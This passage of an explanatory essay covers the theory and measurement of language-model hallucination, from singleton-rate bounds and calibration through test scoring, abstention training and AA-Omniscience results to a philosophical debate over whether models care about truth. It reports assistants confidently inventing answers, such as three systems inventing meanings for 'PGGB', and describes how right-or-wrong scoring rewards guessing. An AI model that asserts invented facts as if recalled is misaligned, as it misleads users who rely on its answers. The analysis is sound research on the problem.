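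The singleton rate also estimates how much the text leaves out, an idea that came from Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If one of the ten examples is removed at random, the person it mentions will be missing from the other nine only if the example was a singleton, which has a probability of 0.2. The removed example stands in for the next one someone writes, so about 20 per cent of future examples should concern people the text has not yet mentioned. Statisticians call this share the *missing mass*. The estimate is very rough with ten examples, but with a million it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value 99 per cent of the time.

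The errors that the theorem shows to be unavoidable concern people who never appeared in the training data, not the singletons. The argument would hold even if a model memorised both councillors' birthdays perfectly. A real model that also forgets facts that appeared only once will do worse.

Collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. Much of what people write, such as the minutes of public meetings, contains details that nobody repeats.

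### From writing to judging

The proof for question-answering models turns a base model into a classifier of statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. We test it on a mixture in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are picked at random from E.

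Let err be the share of the model's own output that is false, and let err_iiv be the judge's error rate, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid?". Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model produces a statement from this set and how often one occurs in real text.

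The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies false output from the model. A false statement that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up, say, 10 per cent of real text, about 10 per cent of a calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. There are only |V| valid statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so at most |V|/|E| of this output can be valid and the rest must be false.

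For example, suppose a model produces only statements about one person's birthday and has no information about the date. It gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge therefore classifies all the false statements correctly but none of the true ones, which gives err_iiv = 1/2. With one valid statement and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

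The inequality quantifies how a missing signal produces false statements. If the model's probabilities separate true statements from false ones, err_iiv is small, and so is the minimum rate of false statements that the bound sets. If they don't, that minimum can be as much as twice the judge's error rate. The judge uses only the model's output probabilities, so information that a probe can read from hidden states doesn't reduce err_iiv unless it also affects those probabilities.

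No judge can tell true answers from false ones when the facts are arbitrary and missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that the answers are drawn at random after training, which is possible because nothing in the training depended on them. Any judge is then wrong half the time on average. Because the model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, it must be at least close to the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

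### The floor for birthdays

Putting these steps together gives the main bound. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

- sr is the singleton rate.
- min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for chance, because N examples give only an estimate of the missing mass.
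- δ is the miscalibration, now measured over pairs of questions and answers.

Suppose sr is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is 0.0055. The table shows the floor before subtracting δ, for different amounts of text.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None, since the result is below zero |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
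| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The floor is lower for small N mainly because the proof generously rounds up its allowance for chance to get a simple formula, so the table doesn't mean that models trained on less text make fewer errors. Without this rounding, the same proof gives a floor of about 0.17 for a million examples.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the floor can't be much higher than this. They construct a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays and 100 million examples, this limit is 0.201, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can guarantee is between 18 and 20 per cent.

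### A model that knows exactly what it has seen

The model in this second proof has an exact record of which answers it has seen. When it answers a birthday question with a date, it uses the date in the text if there is one and otherwise picks a date at random. It also says "I don't know" to each question exactly as often as the text does, whether or not it has seen the answer.

Even if this model correctly reported the origin of every answer, about 20 per cent of its responses would still be false birthdays. Information about an answer's origin prevents errors only if the model uses it to decide what to answer.

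If the same model says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen the answer, it makes no errors. But if the training text always gives a date, the model is no longer calibrated, because it abstains on about 20 per cent of questions. This raises δ to about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and removes the floor on errors. Missing facts force errors when the model answers as readily as its training text does.

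### Experiments with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether false statements increase with the share of *monofacts*, their term for facts that appear once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

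To vary the monofact rate, they copied each record a random number of times, using a distribution that gives a few records very many copies. They trained each model on 10,000 records sampled from these copies, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted those that matched no true record. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

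The error rate of 50 per cent is well below the monofact rate of 100 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. Bigram models can also start a record with one film and finish it with the genre and year of another by the same director, so some of the false records may come from the model's limited context and not from gaps in the data.

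The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated models. They took a subset of the training records and counted each pair of neighbouring items in them one extra time, which made the model overconfident about those records without adding new facts. The share of false records fell. When they did this for the whole training set, the effect disappeared, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

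Miao and Kearns found a similar effect when they fine-tuned language models on biographies. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. They conclude that developers should reconsider the common practice of removing all duplicates from training text. A repeated example is arguably no longer a monofact, so repetition may change both terms of the bound, though only slightly when monofacts are common.

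These results support the direction of the theory more than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied widely with model type, model size and data, so they advise against treating the bound as an equation. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave Google's Gemini made-up statements in its prompt. Hallucination rose with the monofact rate when a few facts were repeated very often. But they found no relationship when the repetitions followed a bell curve, which produced only monofact rates between 70 and 90 per cent. The published paper lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers, so a test by a more independent group would be useful.

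### Errors in the training text

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that this strengthens the result, since models produce falsehoods even when trained on perfect text and should produce more when trained on real text.

The assumption also means that the theorem does not cover memorised falsehoods. If a thousand pages repeat the same wrong birthday for an actor, the claim is not a singleton. Adding those pages to the training data lowers the singleton rate, but the model learns to give the wrong date. A developer who used the singleton rate to measure factual reliability would record an improvement. Kalai and colleagues mention copied errors as a separate cause, "garbage in, garbage out", but don't analyse them formally.

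### Facts with a partial pattern

The assumption that facts follow no pattern holds well for birthdays, but not for many other facts. A model can often guess a birthplace from a name, as with Astrid Lindgren. If it guessed a third of the missing birthplaces correctly, it would make a third fewer errors on them.

Science depends on guesses of this kind. Under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of stating a truth that its training text lacks, because true statements are extremely rare among the unseen ones and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. When a model proposes candidates from this group, the expected ratio of true to false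 proposals lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being true, the model makes on average nine false proposals for each true one.

They tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In both fields and in two families of models, models trained on data with more monofacts made more correct discoveries. A high singleton rate can therefore be a source of correct discoveries as well as falsehoods. It indicates that the training text leaves out a lot, and where the subject has some structure, a model can correctly guess part of what is missing.

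### Whether base models are calibrated

A large δ would make the bound uninformative, but Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that ordinary training makes δ small. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the training loss changes with s at a rate of magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, changing s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training has not finished.

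This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training has already made it. Training rarely reaches a true minimum of the loss, but the argument requires only that this one simple adjustment no longer lowers the loss, which is a much weaker condition.

The usual evidence is that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration, which concerns the facts a model generates. Someone with access to the training data could measure δ directly by comparing how often training examples and the model's outputs exceed the threshold.

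*Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, proving that a model that gives probability to statements outside its training text must hallucinate at a comparable rate, even if the text is very large. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never goes beyond the training text.

### How often the text says "I don't know"

People rarely write down that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a base model has few examples of abstention to imitate. Adding more examples would help less than one might expect. Kalai and colleagues stress that their bound already covers text with many abstentions. A calibrated model learns how often writers answer "I don't know" to a given question, which depends on what the writers knew, not on what the model has stored. Chen and colleagues' base models failed to express uncertainty, which fits this account.

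The theorem also assumes that the training text consists of questions and answers, and that each question appears in it with the same relative frequency as users ask it. Real training text is very different. If users ask about obscure people more often than those people appear in the text, the error rate will be higher than we would expect from the singleton rate.

### Errors that the singleton rate doesn't predict

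A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the bound gives only a minimum rate of false statements. Titles of books and articles should have a low singleton rate, since authors and publishers advertise their work and a typical title appears many times online. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles. The bound also doesn't predict false answers that come from strong associations, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace, since the true answer appears many times in the training text.

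The singleton rate is even less useful for predicting errors in arithmetic, since a model can correctly add numbers it has never seen together. Errors on facts that follow a rule depend on how well the model has learned that rule. The inequality relating errors in writing to errors in judging still applies, but here the model misjudges statements because it is poor at the task, not because the text lacks information.

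Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so the difference lay in how they approached the task. A similar change of method would not help a model find a birthday that was never recorded.

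### Why deployed systems need not hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves a bound only for calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

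Post-training can move an assistant in the same direction, by teaching it to abstain more often than writers do in its training text. This miscalibration need not mislead anyone, because an assistant that declines to guess a birthday can still state its confidence accurately in the answers it does give. An assistant with a search tool can also look up some of the facts missing from its training text, but not a birthday that nobody has put online.

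Assistants still guess, though no theorem requires them to. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and none searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers persist largely because tests reward guessing.

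## Training and testing models to answer, abstain or check

A model that can distinguish a recalled birthday from an invented one still has to choose whether to give the date, hedge with "sometime in autumn", decline to answer, or look the date up. The best choice depends on how likely the date is to be right and how harmful a mistake would be, but most tests of language models don't penalize mistakes.

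### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to 1. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when it is lower. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. Kalai and colleagues, who propose tests with this rule, give a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but the correct value under their formula is 3.

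How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. A wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz but can do a great deal in court. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) mentions a penalty of more than $110,000 for lawyers who submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight made-up quotations.

How a model arrived at an answer affects the rule only by changing p, the model's confidence in that answer. A model might be justified in being 95 per cent confident of a birthday it knows it has recalled, but should lower that to 1 in 365 if it knows it has only filled in a typical date. Models also recall popular misconceptions, often with high confidence, and would state them under this rule.

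An answer's origin matters more directly for how to check it. A calculator can check a doubtful sum, but a doubtful birthday needs a search. When a model can search, it should also be more confident before answering from memory. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining scores 0. Each search deducts 0.1 points and finds the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the model abstains when it finds nothing. The expected score from searching is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points. If an answer from memory has probability p of being correct, its expected score is 2p − 1, which is higher than 0.7 only if p is above 0.85, compared with a threshold of 0.5 when the model can't search.

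### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring sets t = 0, so a wrong answer carries no penalty. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |
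| 9 | 60 | −260 |

The guesser scores higher in the first row, and it would still do so if its guesses were much worse, because even a random birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point and an abstention earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

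"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" could score below a passable answer containing a hallucination. Some of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, which may accept a wrong answer if it is stated confidently.

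Adding a separate test for hallucination doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's ranking on the other tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the mainstream tests to penalise errors and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, as some school examinations have done. A single model can then adjust to each threshold and score best at all of them, whereas with a hidden threshold the best level of caution would depend on the penalty.

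Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now counts avoiding hallucination in its overall index, which combines nine tests. In the version described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, avoiding hallucination makes up 5 per cent of the total and factual accuracy 10 per cent. Other question-and-answer tests in the index, such as HLE-Diamond, still give a wrong answer the same score as an abstention.

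### What post-training teaches a model to do with its doubts

Post-training can weaken the link between what a model has stored and what it states. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on new information can lower a model's hallucination rate at first and raise it later. A plausible reason for the later rise is that each unfamiliar fact rewards the model for stating something its weights don't support. If the fact is a date, for example, the model can lower its training loss by storing that date, but it may also learn a general habit of supplying dates. If the model has an internal signal that it lacks a fact, such examples train it to answer despite that signal.

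On this account, whether a training example does harm depends on the model. A date that a large model has already learned may be new to a small one, so training both on the same example answers could teach the large model to report what it has stored and the small one to make things up.

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention more directly. The model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, this encourages guessing, as a test scored the same way does. According to *TIAR* (2026), Wei and colleagues reduced hallucination by giving right answers, abstentions and wrong answers different rewards.

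*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect across several models and datasets. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off, as the threshold rule predicts. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + r)/2. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent.

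This kind of training can also fail if a model learns to abstain so readily that it abstains on every attempt at a question. The attempts then all get the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) identifies this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors, and adds that the option of abstaining can disable the mechanism that keeps a model close to its starting point.

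Some methods deal with questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as those with a missing condition. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining in a fixed format, and rewards it more if it correctly explains what is missing. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way became better at abstaining and kept its performance on answerable questions. But this is weak evidence that a model can notice gaps in its own knowledge, which is a different skill from noticing gaps in a question.

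Training with rewards can teach a model where to set its threshold for answering, and perhaps how to use information in its hidden states that previously didn't affect its answers. It can do little when the hidden states barely differ between right and wrong answers. This is probably why Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked on unfamiliar names but largely failed on false associations with famous ones.

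### A test that penalises wrong answers

The most widely reported test of this behaviour is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built at Artificial Analysis. An automated system writes questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes those that are ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one document. The original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering.

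Models answer without search or documents. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "25" is partially correct. A partially correct answer earns no more than an abstention, so a model can't improve its score by hedging instead of abstaining.

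If a model gets c of n questions right and i wrong, then

accuracy = c/n,

hallucination rate = i/(n − c),

index = 100 × (c − i)/n.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The index subtracts a point for every wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen a lot since then, although the current version, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, some public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have learned the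 published answers.

The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on accuracy with 79 per cent and on the index, now called the Net Score, with 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. This rate covers only the questions that Carbon didn't get right, so its wrong answers are an even smaller share of all questions. Voss gives the rate as 4.2 per cent and wrongly describes Carbon as hallucinating that often.

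### Knowing more and recognising ignorance

How often Fable 5.2 answered wrongly when it lacked the right answer can be calculated from its accuracy and its index score. The current index still runs from −100 to 100, is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, and doesn't penalise refusals, which fits the original formula. The figures for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, fit it too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this model had an accuracy of 67.2 per cent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent. It therefore answered 0.726 × 32.8 = 23.8 per cent of all questions wrongly. Subtracting this from 67.2 gives 43.4, and the published index was 43.

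For Fable 5.2, wrong answers make up 79 − 67 = 12 per cent of all questions. It failed to give the right answer to 21 per cent, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51 to 63 per cent.

Voss reports that Carbon answers at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. Fable 5.2 takes the top three places on the index at different effort settings, with a lowest score of 64, so Carbon scores at most 64. Because Carbon gives so few wrong answers, its accuracy must then be below about 66 per cent. Fable 5.2 therefore answers at least 13 more questions in every hundred correctly. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with about once in 24 times for Carbon.

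The most accurate model did not have one of the lowest hallucination rates, which suggests that recognising ignorance does not come automatically with knowledge. Older results show the same pattern. In 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a model whose index score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but whose hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50 per cent.

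However, the hallucination rate is a flawed measure of the second ability. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could have achieved this by declining to answer almost every question. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer, its rate would rise from 57 per cent (12/21) to 60 per cent (12/20).

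The two rates also cover different sets of questions. Fable 5.2's rate comes from the 21 per cent that it missed, which are probably harder on average than the larger share that Carbon missed. A model that has learned something about nearly everything may also have more trouble detecting gaps in its knowledge. If every name in the test is familiar to it, a familiarity signal does not indicate that a particular fact is missing.

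### Different signals or different thresholds

A model with a reliable signal for when its answers are likely to be wrong will still hallucinate often if it answers whenever it has a small chance of being right. For example, a perfectly calibrated model facing 100 questions might have 95 per cent confidence on 50 of them, 50 per cent on 30 and 5 per cent on 20. The table shows its expected results under three policies.

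| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer above 75 per cent confidence | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 5% | 45 |
| Answer above 25 per cent confidence | 62.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 47% | 45 |
| Always answer | 63.5 | 36.5 | 0 | 100% | 27 |

The knowledge and the signal are the same in every row, yet the hallucination rate ranges from 5 to 100 per cent. Accuracy also changes, because it includes lucky guesses. A difference in policy could therefore explain most of the gap in hallucination rates between Carbon and Fable 5.2, and part of the gap in accuracy.

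The change from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 might have been of this kind. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent, and the index stayed level. Wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 per cent of all questions, the same 1.8-point increase as right answers. Artificial Analysis links the higher hallucination rate to the model's attempting more questions. A model that had learned nothing new could have produced the same figures by attempting another 3.6 questions in every hundred and getting half of them right.

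Two Gemini models show a change in the other direction. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a hallucination rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. For its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis reported an index of 33 and an accuracy of 55 per cent, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, from 56 to 55 per cent, but wrong answers fell from about 39 to 22 per hundred questions.

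If both models had the same knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one right answer for every 17 wrong ones it avoided. Abstaining at random could not produce that ratio, so the model must have had a signal that separated right answers from wrong ones well. The older model may have had the same signal without using it, or training may have created or improved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have known more than the older model and lost the extra right answers by abstaining, in which case it lost more right answers than the ratio suggests.

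The current test has one fixed penalty, and its instruction to answer only if confident doesn't specify how confident a model must be. A tester could separate signal from policy by repeating the questions with different stated penalties and plotting right answers against wrong ones. Two models that differ only in policy would lie on the same curve, and a model with a better signal would avoid more errors for each right answer it withheld.

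The penalty also determines which model looks more reliable. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, while Carbon would score at least 24, even if its accuracy were only 45 per cent. The comparison is unfair to Fable 5.2, which was not told about this penalty and might have abstained far more often if it had been. But a user who needs 90 per cent confidence and gives no special instructions would be better off with Carbon.

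### Judging a fact and producing it

A model might make better decisions about when to answer if it drafted an answer and then judged it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models often judge facts more accurately than they produce them. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, each worded in ten different ways. The models learned to say whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they mostly lost the ability to produce the old ones but kept more of the ability to judge them.

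The researchers tested larger models for the same gap by asking them about basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50 per cent of the time. It accepted 80 per cent of true scores and rejected 88 per cent of altered ones.

These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because guessing would get half the judgements right but almost none of the scores. GPT-5.4 averaged 84 per cent on the judgements. A model that knew 68 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would do equally well, so the fairer comparison is 68 per cent with 50. Judging may also need less information, since a vague memory that the home team won is enough to reject some false scores.

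Suppose GPT-5.4 answered 100 of these questions, then kept only the answers it judged correct. It would keep 40 of its 50 right answers. If it rejected its own errors as reliably as it rejected the scores the researchers had altered, it would also keep 6 of its 50 wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its total would rise from 0 to 34. That assumption is generous, because a model's own errors come from the same associations it would use to judge them, and Lee and colleagues' truth direction failed on answers the model had written itself. Davidson and colleagues did not test this kind of self-checking.

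Models can also make mistakes when judging whether an answer is correct. When the researchers retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both as correct. Larger models showed slight signs of the same confusion about the American pop charts. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. A model that checks its draft by judging its own answers may therefore accept an outdated fact.

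Asking a second model is only a partly independent check, because both models can fail on the same questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each got more than 90 per cent of the share prices right, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as expected by chance.

GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most requests to produce facts about poorly covered subjects, but it was less cautious when the researchers asked it to judge proposed answers. Davidson and colleagues think post-training was probably designed to produce these refusals. If so, Nano's abstention depends on the form of the question as well as on what it knows. This is further evidence that a low hallucination rate can reflect a policy of refusing certain requests more than a general awareness of ignorance.

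### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience tests models without search, so its figures overstate the errors of an assistant that can look things up. If a model never stored a public birthday, it can often find it with one query. A model with search still has several decisions to make, and a signal that it lacks the answer would help with most of them.

The model first has to recognise that it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that models with a poor sense of what they know use tools when they don't need them and fail to use them when they do. The three assistants that invented meanings for "PGGB" made the second mistake.

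A model that checks by searching also needs the right search terms. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question where "MCP" clearly stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that hasn't learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and get results about the wrong subject.

Finally, the model has to judge what it finds. Davidson and colleagues note that a model must still choose among candidate answers when it uses retrieval, and that language models write a growing share of the pages it retrieves. Even with the right documents, a model can misreport them. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, models receive all the case documents, and a piece of work gets no credit if it contains any material hallucination, such as a passage attributed to a document that doesn't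 contain it. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one otherwise thorough answer to another.

If the search finds nothing, the model must again choose between guessing and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing then too. The search may also return the wrong person's birthday, if the right one is not online and someone else has the same name, and the model has to notice that the page is about someone else.

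## Whether a system without such signals can care about truth

Someone who invents a birthday and gives it in the same tone as one they remember doesn't seem to care whether it is right. The same thought leads to an argument about language models:

1. To care about the truth of one's assertions is to treat those one has grounds for differently from those one has no grounds for.
2. Treating them differently requires some access to the difference.
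3. Language models lack this access.
4. Language models therefore do not care about the truth of what they assert.

Grounds are whatever makes an assertion likely to be true, such as a completed calculation or a memory of a reliable book.

Premise 1 should state only a necessary condition for caring about truth, because the argument is strongest when it assumes least. Different treatment can mean hedging, checking or staying silent. Any internal state that varies with the grounds and can affect the output counts as access, whether or not it is conscious. Read this way, the argument is valid and needs no theory of machine minds, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If a premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to deny that models care about truth, but that does not show that they do.

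### Frankfurt on bullshit

The best-known account of indifference to truth is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986), republished as a book in 2005. Frankfurt argues that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times (2023), he writes that the truth-values of the bullshitter's statements are "of no central interest to him". Nobody can lie without thinking that they know the truth, but bullshit "requires no such conviction". Philosophy Now points out that bullshit can even be true. For example, an estate agent who calls every street quiet will be right about some of them.

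Frankfurt's second condition, in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, is that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. An estate agent does this by pretending to describe the street while really just selling the house.

Not all of Frankfurt's examples meet this condition. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, once told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was at most careless about the facts, and she had no hidden purpose. This distinction matters for machines because a program might be careless about the facts but incapable of having a hidden purpose.

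### ChatGPT as a bullshitter

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's account to ChatGPT. Wyatt's *Output first* explains their distinction between *soft* bullshit, which involves only indifference to the truth of an utterance, and *hard* bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Hicks and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's bullshit is at least soft and perhaps hard.

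Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, so it is indifferent to it. If it has some, they come from what its developers built it to do, which is to produce text that passes for human writing. Such a system will do better than chance because true sentences are often likely continuations, but human bullshitters also say some true things. Hicks and colleagues therefore count ChatGPT's true statements as bullshit too, and they object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a failed attempt to report the world.

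The first half of the dilemma says that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth because it has no intentions. This proves little, since a rock has no intentions either and nobody calls it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. That is a good reason to worry about the text, but it doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. And if lacking intentions is enough for indifference, no discovery about hidden states and no amount of checking could change the verdict. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that is not an agent.

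The second half is a claim about what training produces, and here the evidence does matter. Next-token training doesn't reward truth as such, but that doesn't show that the trained system is indifferent to it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, whether or not they valued accuracy, and it still produced some people who care about truth. Developers have also added training that does reward correct answers. Wyatt reports a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent.

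*Has the world gone botshit crazy* (Routledge, 2025) argues that this and other replies do not fully engage with Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. Routledge finds their critique implausible in its implications and incoherent in its aims, and draws on philosophical theories of what it means for an artefact to have a function. The second half of the dilemma depends on this question. Developers select a language model first for predicting text, then for pleasing raters and passing tests. It is hard to see why only predicting text should count as the model's real aim.

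### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

Gunkel and Coghlan suggest that we call some outputs bullshit because of their flaws, regardless of the model's attitudes. Wyatt turns this into a definition, on which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. If ChatGPT supplies a list of five recent articles and none of them exists, the list is bullshit by this definition, but a review in which Claude finds real flaws that a draft's author had missed is not. Hicks and colleagues would have to call both bullshit.

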